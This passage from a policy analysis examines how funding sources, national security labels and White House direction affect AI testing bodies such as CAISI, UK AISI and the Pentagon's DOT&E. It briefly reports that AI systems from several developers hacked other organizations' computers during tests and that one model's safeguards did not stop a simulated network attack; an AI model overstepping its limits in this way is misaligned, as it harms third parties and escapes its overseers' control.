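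Gifts need no new duty, and some have already reached the field. AISI's Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund announced in July 2025, had backing from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The fund pays outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. The same funding would be harder to defend if it paid the people who test Anthropic's models. Foundations don't sell models, but their boards can change priorities without notice, and critics can say that a donor's views about AI risk shaped the findings.

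Private evaluators face the conflict more directly. Many are small and could come to depend on the companies whose products they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. An evaluator with three clients will be reluctant to publish a result that would lose it one of them. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the findings and would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on whether licensed inspectors were independent. But the largest developers would still choose and pay their own inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill better than the June draft but still in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

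The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI developers pay for testing without choosing their testers. Developers would pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. The memo favors private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so even a body created by Congress could come under partisan pressure. However, the fees would be voluntary, so developers with a lot to hide would have little reason to join.

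## Does a national security label bring money that lasts?

The argument for a security label depends on lawmakers paying more for testing they see as protecting the country, and continuing to pay when governments change. Both can be checked against budget records, but few relevant records exist so far. CAISI got its new name in June 2025, and Congress has passed only one full-year budget for the Commerce Department since then.

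The table compares CAISI and AISI with four other bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small Commerce Department office, enforces American export controls, including those on AI chips. CISA defends civilian government networks. NIST's laboratories and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have no security label.

| Body | Security label | Earlier budget | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
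| CAISI | Since June 2025 | Up to $10 million (FY2026) | $28 million (FY2027 request) |
| BIS | Throughout | $235 million (FY2026) | $450 million (request), $414.2 million (Senate) |
| CISA | Throughout | About $3 billion (before recent cuts) | A cut of $707 million or about $360 million (request) |
| NIST laboratories | None | $843.9 million (FY2026) | $729.2 million (request), $725.4 million (House) |
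| NSF | None | $8.75 billion (FY2026) | $3.96 billion (request), $7 billion (House), $8.83 billion (Senate) |
| AISI | Since February 2025 | £66 million (2025-26) | £60 million a year to 2029-30 |

All the American figures in the last column are proposals by the president or a committee, and Congress may provide very different amounts.

### CAISI and the rest of NIST

CAISI's budget request is the best evidence that a national security label brings money. The president asked to add $17 million to the center's budget while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories by 14 percent.

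Security is only one possible reason for the increase. Gates and Szakal's slides list commercial aims first, including wider use of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and tests for hacking, chemical and biological risks second. The administration also favored AI in departments where the purpose wasn't testing. According to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*, its budget request included $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, part of it for supercomputers at two national laboratories.

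Other NIST programs with security uses got no such increase. Quantum computers may one day break the codes that protect government secrets, and biotechnology matters to defense against biological weapons. Gates and Szakal list both among the fields that NIST would protect, but only CAISI would expand. CAISI's increase may therefore have more to do with the AI label than the security label.

Congress hasn't yet raised the center's funding ceiling, which is still the $10 million it was before Lutnick renamed the center. Lawmakers may have had too little time to respond, since committees were already working on the FY2026 bills in the summer of 2025.

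### Congress also protects programs without the label

For FY2026, the president proposed cutting NIST's budget by about $325 million. Congress instead raised it from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million, excluding earmarks, even though NIST had no national security label.

The FY2027 cut to NIST's regular programs would be $330 million. MeriTalk and Government Executive both report a cut of $993 million, but $663 million of that is the previous year's earmarks, which aren't part of those programs. The $330 million cut would take $175 million from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, $115 million from the laboratories and $40 million from construction and repairs.

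The Senate's bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, about $250 million more than the request, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House committee restored funding for the manufacturing program but not for the laboratories.

The president also proposed cutting NSF by more than half, while Senate appropriators proposed a small increase. An agency can therefore survive a proposed cut without presenting its work as national security. But CAISI needs to grow, which is harder than surviving a proposed cut.

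### Export controls received nearly all of what the president asked for

BIS is better evidence than CAISI that the label brings money, because Senate appropriators have agreed to a large increase. The president requested $215 million more than the $235 million BIS received in FY2026, while proposing to cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by 12.2 percent. The Senate bill would provide BIS with $414.2 million, which includes 83 percent of the requested increase.

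However, BIS already had a security mission when Congress held its budget at about $191 million in both FY2024 and FY2025, so the security label alone can't explain why the budget later changed. During that time, lawmakers became more worried about smuggled AI chips, a problem that MacKenzie linked to the bureau's lack of money. The administration also wanted more semiconductor import investigations, which can lead to tariffs.

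BIS also has work that members of Congress can easily count. The White House budget office said the money would pay for new law enforcement agents to pursue the theft of American technology. CAISI has no agents, cases or fines, and it recently stopped publishing evaluations, its main product. A larger BIS budget would show that Congress will pay for security in the Commerce Department, but not that it will pay for testing.

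BIS gets its money from the same annual bill as CAISI. If the bureau's budget increase becomes law, it will weaken the argument that AI testing has to move to the Pentagon or the NSA to get security money.

### CISA and the limits of the label

The president proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by $707 million, roughly a quarter, despite the word "security" in its name. The detailed budget appendix shows a cut of only about $360 million, and MeriTalk found no explanation for the difference.

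The cut was political. The White House budget office accused CISA of focusing more on censorship than on protecting critical systems, a complaint that goes back to the agency's work on election misinformation. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that CISA was spending only $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, according to Government Executive.

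CISA's experience matters to AI testers because they also judge the content that software produces. The Trump administration has told CAISI to look for censorship in Chinese models, and a later president could decide that this work was political, an accusation that a security label wouldn't protect the center from.

The White House asked to cut about $491 million from CISA in FY2026, but lawmakers from both parties favored a cut of $134 million. The national security label may have helped, but Congress also resisted cuts at NIST and NSF, so the label's effect is hard to isolate. CISA then went without a full-year budget because a dispute over immigration enforcement held up the Homeland Security bill. Despite Congress's resistance to the budget cuts, the executive branch shrank the agency, which had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in April 2026 than in January 2025.

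### AISI after its renaming

In Britain, a small cut to AISI's budget followed the security label. AISI is the only one of the DSIT plan's nine budget lines with "security" in its name. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science and by far the largest line, would grow by 13 percent between 2025-26 and 2029-30.

The 2025-26 budget year began in April 2025, about six weeks after Kyle announced the new name, so both of AISI's figures in the table come from after the change and can't show its effect. Ministers might have cut AISI further without the label. The plan shows only that renaming the institute didn't lead to a growing budget.

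AISI's funding is still more predictable than that of any American body in the table. The UK Treasury plans several years ahead for both civilian and military departments, while NSF and BIS depend on Congress for funding each year.

### What happened to the reconciliation money

The Pentagon's request for DAWG, its office for drones and autonomous weapons, is large, but little of the money may arrive because 98 percent of it depends on reconciliation. For the Pentagon's whole FY2027 budget, the share is slightly less than a quarter, or $350 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

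On June 9, 2026, Republican senators Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's defense appropriators, and Susan Collins, who chairs the full Appropriations Committee, were already questioning whether a third reconciliation bill could pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). The first two had passed since Trump returned to office.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, soon said that if the bill failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). This would be hard to do because conventional aircraft and ships have contractors, workers and supporters in Congress, while DAWG is a new office whose suppliers include many young companies. Appropriators would also have to agree to the trade.

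To use reconciliation, both chambers must first adopt the same budget resolution, which sets the size of the bill. In July, House Republicans proposed a $95 billion resolution with $60 billion for defense, about a sixth of the $350 billion Trump sought. The House adopted it by two votes, but the Senate didn't vote on a resolution before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026).

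The Pentagon kept making plans that depended on the money. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose start-up money was also supposed to come from reconciliation (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). In October, he asked for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

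Democrats won control of the next Congress, which left Republicans about two months to act. On November 12, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the whole $350 billion defense package immediately. But they had already scaled back their plans before the elections, and some lawmakers worried about the cost (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes, in CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

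Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that by November 19, Republicans had lost hope of passing the reconciliation package, and many didn't want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the national debt. Four days later, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time and expected a final defense budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion Trump wanted.

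Trump repeated his request for $1.5 trillion at a defense conference in California on the weekend of December 5, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. Officials there were considering a much smaller increase to replace munitions, which Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, put at $45 billion. Negotiators ended the weekend without an agreement on the annual spending bills, and the reconciliation package has almost no chance of becoming law before the new Congress meets in January.

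### The money that moved into the annual bill

Senate appropriators kept part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into ordinary annual funding in their defense bill. The largest share appears to be for munitions. The bill provides $40.6 billion for multi-year missile contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, all of which the administration had wanted to fund mostly or wholly through reconciliation. DAWG would get $3 billion more.

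The $3 billion is a small fraction of DAWG's request but a large increase over its FY2026 budget. If it comes on top of the $1 billion in the annual request, DAWG's budget would grow about eighteenfold. The House Appropriations Committee would provide $1 billion, more than four times the FY2026 amount. Both committees would also fund a separate joint task force on drone defense, with $1.4 billion in the House bill and an additional $2 billion in the Senate's.

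The security label will have brought DAWG money even if reconciliation fails. It hasn't yet brought lasting money, because no annual budget at the new level has become law, let alone a second one.

In its statement on the defense bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it preferred annual funding because programs that need years of steady money can't rely on "one-time infusions of cash alone", and because a stopgap law doesn't extend money from a reconciliation bill. The Pentagon had also committed only half of the July 2025 reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it. Slow spending does let an agency keep working during a budget dispute, but once the money is gone, the program has no previous annual budget for a stopgap to continue.

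Congress's delays affect annual defense money too. In FY2025, according to the committee, the military operated under a stopgap funding law for an entire fiscal year for the first time in its history. CAISI was also under a stopgap that year, so moving the center into the defense bill wouldn't have prevented that.

### The Pentagon cut its own testers

The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's independent test office suggests that testing may not do well inside a defense department. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after complaints that the military was buying weapons without testing them realistically. DOT&E oversees tests of major weapons, including those that use AI, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Its independence is established by law, and supporters of a civilian testing body want the same for CAISI.

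On May 28, 2025, Hegseth announced that he was cutting the office from 94 people to about 45 and replacing its leader. He gave it a week to make the changes. He said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

About five weeks later, Congress gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion in the first reconciliation package of Trump's second term. The department was cutting its independent testing staff just as it received a large sum for new weapons. The military services still run many tests themselves, so total testing may not have fallen by half. But the services also want to buy the weapons, and Congress created DOT&E to check their results.

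Appropriators didn't take the $300 million out of the budget, and DOT&E's account fell by only 4 percent in FY2026. The law kept the office in existence but not at a useful size. Hegseth halved its staff despite the funding, and for FY2027 the Pentagon asked to cut the account by two-thirds.

Some members of Congress seem interested in DOT&E's structure. The House defense policy bill for FY2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the contents list published by Bill Sponsor. Deputies would be of limited help without staff to do the work.

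DOT&E is one case, and it tests aircraft and ships as well as software, but it gives a good reason to doubt that testing budgets grow along with a defense department's budget. Testers can delay programs that their superiors want to finish, which gives those superiors a motive to limit testing. If AI testing moved into the Pentagon, its budget would depend partly on officials with that motive. CAISI's superiors at Commerce may have a weaker form of it, since they want American companies to sell more AI.

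### Four decades of defense and civilian budgets

National security budgets grow faster than civilian ones in some periods, but they also fall more sharply. The table uses the Congressional Budget Office's historical figures for yearly spending from funds that Congress approves annually. Spending lags behind appropriations, since a ship, for example, can take years to build, so these figures understate the swings in appropriations. The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation.

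| Period | Defense | Civilian programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1989 | $135 billion to $304 billion (up 126%) | $142 billion to $185 billion (up 30%) |
| 1989 to 1996 | $304 billion to $266 billion (down 13%) | $185 billion to $267 billion (up 44%) |
| 1996 to 2011 | $266 billion to $699 billion (up 163%) | $267 billion to $648 billion (up 143%) |
| 2011 to 2015 | $699 billion to $583 billion (down 17%) | $648 billion to $585 billion (down 10%) |
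| 2015 to 2019 | $583 billion to $676 billion (up 16%) | $585 billion to $661 billion (up 13%) |

Defense spending grew quickly during Ronald Reagan's military buildup and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It shrank after the Cold War and as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by more than a quarter between 1989 and 1996, when prices rose by at least a fifth. Civilian spending kept growing during those years.

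From 1981 to 2019, defense and civilian spending grew at about the same average rate, a little over 4 percent a year. Defense spending fell in 11 of those 39 years and civilian spending in 7. Defense growth also varied more from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.6 for civilian programs.

2019 is a reasonable year to end the comparison. Pandemic relief raised civilian spending by more than a third in 2020, and including that year and its aftermath would make civilian spending look much more volatile. The emergency had little to do with the ordinary budgets of agencies like NIST.

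These totals can't predict what will happen to an office with a $10 million budget, because Congress can double or abolish one that small without visibly changing either column. But the totals do count against the idea that defense money is steadier. A security label ties a program to the public's sense of danger, which helps its funding when lawmakers are worried and hurts it when the threat seems to recede. AI may be unusual because the danger could keep growing for decades, and defense money for testing could grow with it.

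### Budget results that would settle the question

The final FY2027 Commerce bill will give the earliest evidence. If Congress provides CAISI with $20 million or more while cutting NIST's laboratories to about $725 million, it will have agreed with the president to put CAISI ahead of the rest of NIST. If CAISI stays at $10 million or $11 million, Congress didn't share the White House's preference for an increase. A full-year stopgap would leave the question open, since it would hold nearly all funding at current levels.

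Even a large increase for CAISI wouldn't show whether security or AI in general had persuaded lawmakers. The rest of NIST's AI program, which works on standards and measurement, would be a useful comparison. It received about $45 million in FY2026, and the president asked for about the same in FY2027. If Congress raises both budgets by a similar percentage, it is probably paying for AI in general. If it raises only CAISI's and says it wants more tests of weapons risks and Chinese models, security becomes a much more likely explanation.

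The FY2028 budget will test whether the money lasts. Democrats will control the committees that write the spending bills in 2027, while Trump will still write the budget request. If CAISI's budget stayed above $20 million, it would have outlasted the Republican majority that first considered it. If Democrats cut it because they thought the White House controlled the center, the label would have failed to do what its supporters most want, which is to protect the funding when Congress changes hands.

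DAWG needs an FY2028 annual budget of at least $4 billion, without reconciliation money, to show that its growth is lasting. If its budget falls back to a few hundred million dollars, the record request will have produced one good year at most. Congress will also have to decide whether to accept the two-thirds cut to DOT&E's account. If DAWG keeps its money and DOT&E loses most of its own, the national security label will have protected funding for buying autonomous weapons but not for testing.

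Britain's next Spending Review, planned for 2027, will show whether ministers rank AISI above DSIT's other programs. A larger increase for AISI than for the National Measurement System would be some evidence that the institute's security mission helps it win funding. Another flat settlement of £60 million would suggest that the new name has had little effect on the Treasury's decisions.

These results can't show whether U.S. funding for AI testing will last under a new president, because the next one won't take office until January 2029. If CAISI's budget is still small then, the new administration will have little reason to cut it, so its survival would be weak evidence that a national security label protects funding.

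## What conditions come with national security money

In return for funding AI testing, a security agency might want to keep the results secret, narrow what the testers study, choose who runs the office or buy the products under test. Most of these things have already happened to American testers, but mainly to CAISI, which is funded through a civilian spending bill. The source of the funding therefore can't be the whole explanation.

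### The executive order and the publication halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, which they and the government select together.

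The order doesn't mention CAISI and contains no instruction to stop publishing. It covers hacking but not chemistry or biology, and it allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It also rules out mandatory licensing.

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's story. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models for other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work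 that CAISI was already doing.

The pause was partial. CAISI later published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it had finished testing in July. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. Testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. In October, Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had made with CAISI, and in November, CAISI released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment.

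These publications deal with Chinese models or with test methods, and the Chinese assessments include American models mainly for comparison. Fear of helping hackers does not easily explain this pattern, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it, while an American company can fix or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. Publishing the Chinese results does warn businesses about a product they might adopt, but the officials who imposed the pause may also have wanted to avoid public findings about American companies while negotiating with them over access.

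Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter of June 26 to allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted much of the security case, including the risk that adversaries would steal American technology or poison training data, but argued that public findings help researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI.

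In August, Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on model assessments and explain why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He wanted answers by September 1. His main complaint was that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration had told the center to research that subject and publish the results "as appropriate", which left officials free to publish nothing.

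### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The order's 60-day deadline was August 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by then but described it only in general terms. Allen's organization, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions, and sued on September 1.

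The White House science office responded quickly to Protect Democracy's records request, but it blacked out nearly everything of substance in the 132 pages it released (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides agreed in September on which records the government would produce. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

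In an October 30 letter, Cairncross's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the letter.

| Withheld record | Length | Official grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and protection of internal advice |
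| Draft executive order of May 24, which covers the legal authority | 7 pages | Protection of presidential, internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the same 2015 law and confidential business information |

The office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it had derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies supplied. The grounds for withholding those names are plausible, since attackers could use a list of firms with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. The grounds for withholding the program's rules are weaker, since companies join voluntarily. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

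### The Pentagon's missing weapons reports

The Pentagon's independent weapons test office, DOT&E, receives defense money, and Congress requires it to publish. On July 30, 2026, just over a year after Hegseth cut its staff, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the site with archived copies and found that the list of weapons programs under review had moved too. Readers now need a military or government identity card to open the list.

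The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The reports were unclassified, and POGO found that many of them were still available on the same website in August to anyone who knew the addresses. Hiding the links would therefore do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which could have copied the reports years ago. It would mostly inconvenience journalists, congressional staff and members of the public.

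Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth on August 12 to restore the reports and explain the analysis behind the decision. They noted that the law requires an unclassified version whenever DOT&E's annual report is classified (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) treated the letter as part of a wider dispute over the office's independence. The reports cover ships and aircraft as well as software, but AI weapons would go through the same office.

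### What the testers study

When Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, the Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and assess the state of international competition. Lutnick's stated reason was that earlier rules had held back innovators. The center's tasks don't include discrimination, privacy or effects on workers.

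The word "demonstrable" might have excluded the risk of people losing control of an AI system, which many officials regarded as speculative in 2025. It is less likely to exclude that risk now, because a tester could reasonably call it demonstrated. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed or faced reports that their systems had hacked other organizations' computers during tests.

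AISI's scope changed less than CAISI's, and in a different direction. It dropped bias, added criminal misuse and kept loss of control. It has no published task of helping British companies beat foreign competitors, whereas CAISI's work on competition is explicit. Within four months, the two governments gave their testing bodies security missions but noticeably different jobs, so the security label is a poor guide to scope.

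The testing bodies' international association has also dropped "safety" from its name, though it did not add "security". Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network published its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

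### Who directs CAISI

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The tenure of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ended in April, four days after he started. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. He gave no public reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). In his letter, Khanna called the departure both a resignation and an ouster by the White House, so it is unclear whether Fall left voluntarily.

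Arvind Raman has been running CAISI while also directing NIST, a much larger agency whose laboratories face deep cuts. A permanent CAISI director would have more time to recruit staff and defend the center's budget request to Congress.

In October, Reuters reported that officials from the center would move to the White House. A month later, it became public that they had been asked to report informally to an office there. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions, according to ABC News. Its statement said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Critics fear that reports will be altered to please the AI industry, but nobody has produced an example of this.

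White House offices were already deciding what happened to the most advanced models. In June the national cyber director's office and the science office asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a minor role in that decision, and the same month's restrictions on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

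A security agency wouldn't necessarily protect its testers from this kind of pressure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. It also reports that venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, dropped his opposition to the executive order only after officials cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. If he could win that change from outside the government, moving the testers to another department would not have stopped him.

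### Who sees new models first

In September 2026 the administration reportedly asked AI companies to let American testers see new models before AISI does. Until then, CAISI and AISI had often worked together. NIST (2025) reported that they had jointly found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies then fixed.

The request probably serves the executive order's aim of letting the government and operators of critical infrastructure prepare before a model with strong hacking skills spreads. If the administration treats AISI as one of the "other trusted partners", AISI would have to wait up to 30 days. With a 30-day wait, a company that finished a model 40 days before its planned launch would have ten days left for British tests, unless it delayed the launch.

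American testers already had early access. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A demand to go first therefore adds little to what the United States can learn and would mainly affect Britain. AISI has no legal right to see a model, and an American company has more to lose by displeasing Washington than London. If other governments made the same demand, companies would have to refuse some of them.

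### Funders that are also customers

The Pentagon buys access to commercial AI models for more than a million users. If it also paid for testing those models, its officials would be judging products they had already chosen, and a bad result could embarrass them or delay a program. The NSA has a different conflict of interest. Because it breaks into foreign networks, it might want to use a model that is dangerously good at hacking. It could therefore have reasons not to disclose an ability that a civilian tester would want software companies to know about.

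In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't drop contract limits on using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

That dispute was about the use of models, not test results. But if the Pentagon paid for the government's tests during such a dispute, a harsh report on Anthropic would look like retaliation and a favorable one might never be published, even if the testers had worked honestly.

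Civilian funders have conflicts of interest too, since the Commerce Department promotes American AI and CAISI helps the government buy it. These conflicts are milder, because Commerce doesn't need a particular model to fight a war or collect intelligence.

### Do the conditions come from the money?

CAISI is poor evidence that security money brings restrictions, because it had no security money when the restrictions arrived. Its ceiling in the Commerce bill stayed at $10 million throughout. The executive order provides no funding either, and the only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War pays.

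| Tester | Source of money | Security mission | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department's annual bill | Since June 2025 | Officials paused public reports in June 2026, with exceptions |
| AISI | DSIT, a civilian department | Since February 2025 | Published throughout 2026 |
| DOT&E | Pentagon's annual bill | Always | Published for decades, then removed links in July 2026 |
| Benchmarking under the order | Treasury, defense and homeland security budgets | From the start | Classified from the start |

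UK AISI has a security label but has kept publishing. In 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model was better at hacking than earlier models. In July it released test results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and explained how it measures their skills. In October it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

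The comparison is limited because a science and technology department funds AISI, so its record can't show what would happen if the defense ministry paid. The Mythos evaluation also appeared in spring, before the executive order and the reported American request to go first. A detailed AISI report on an American model released after September would be better evidence that the institute can still publish freely.

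DOT&E is the only one of the four that had defense money and a long public record. It published for decades on defense funding, and the source of that funding hadn't changed when the Pentagon removed the links. But pressure toward secrecy is older than the current administration. POGO warned in 2018 and 2022, under presidents from both parties, that public access to the office's findings was shrinking. Defense departments have lasting reasons to limit what they reveal, and outsiders find it hard to challenge claims about operational security.

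White House direction therefore best explains CAISI's restrictions, with security as the stated or reported reason in some cases. That direction could still work partly through money. The White House budget office normally settles NIST's next budget request in late autumn and winter, so an acting director who wants CAISI's proposed increase to appear again in the FY2028 request has a reason to cooperate. The White House has the same leverage over any executive branch office, whichever bill funds it.

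Security funding could make such restrictions easier to impose and harder to reverse. At Commerce, Cairncross and his colleagues had to tell a civilian office to stop publishing reports it normally published, and a Republican senator objected within three weeks. A classified program would not have published reports in the first place. Its testers would need security clearances, which the government can withdraw, and could be prosecuted for discussing results.

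### When secrecy is justified

Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret beyond protecting dangerous details and trade secrets. Some questions draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and publishing them could reveal what the government knows. Public questions also lose their value, because models trained on them can score well without having the underlying ability.

Classifying the threshold for a "covered frontier model" has a similar justification. A developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

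These arguments apply mainly to details. The Kimi K3 assessment gives average scores, describes the type of network and lists the limits of the test, such as the absence of human defenders. Attackers learn from it that the model is fairly good at hacking, which anyone could discover by downloading it, while hospitals and banks learn that attackers now have such a tool.

Taylor, who set up the institute that became CAISI, argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. He now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, which may benefit from the "standardized testing tools" he calls for. His argument for public benchmarks is still persuasive, because outside researchers can repeat a public test and catch mistakes, which they can't do with the NSA's classified standard.

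Testers could keep their hardest questions secret and publish the easier ones, or publish old questions after replacing them. They could also delay reporting results to give a company time to repair its safeguards. None of these compromises would require the government to hide which models it had tested or what rules it followed.

### Safeguards and their limits

The DOT&E law is a useful model for a duty to publish, because the director must give Congress the unclassified version at the same time as the classified one. Another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Congress could apply both rules to AI testing, whichever agency did it. The House bill to write CAISI into law would allow the director to publish but not require it.

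A duty to publish is weak if nobody enforces it. According to POGO, removing the links appears to violate both laws, yet the Pentagon did it without asking a court or Congress. Warren and Norcross could only write a letter, because they are in the minority. DOT&E must still send its reports to Congress, and a committee that receives an unclassified report can publish it without the Pentagon's help. Democrats will run the committees from January 2027. An AI testing law could send reports to Congress and the public on the same day, so officials couldn't quietly withdraw what committees already had.

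Inspectors general can check work that has to stay classified. They work inside federal departments, can read secret files, and report to both Congress and the department's head. One could examine whether officials had changed a finding, or had classified a report only because it was embarrassing, which the 2009 classification rules forbid. But their independence has weakened since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. The defense secretary can also stop some investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must receive an explanation.

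The Government Accountability Office (GAO) belongs to Congress, so the president can't remove its staff. It reviewed the DOT&E cuts at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee and published the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to Warren and Norcross, the auditors found that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee weapons tests and raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Congress could use a similar audit to check whether CAISI's testers still had the people and access they needed.

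Auditors can't make a department act, though. The two lawmakers wrote that by August the Pentagon hadn't addressed any of the 13 recommendations from an earlier GAO report on weapons testing. Congress tried a stronger rule in the FY2026 defense policy law, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money each year for DOT&E to do its job, but the next request cut the office's account by two-thirds.

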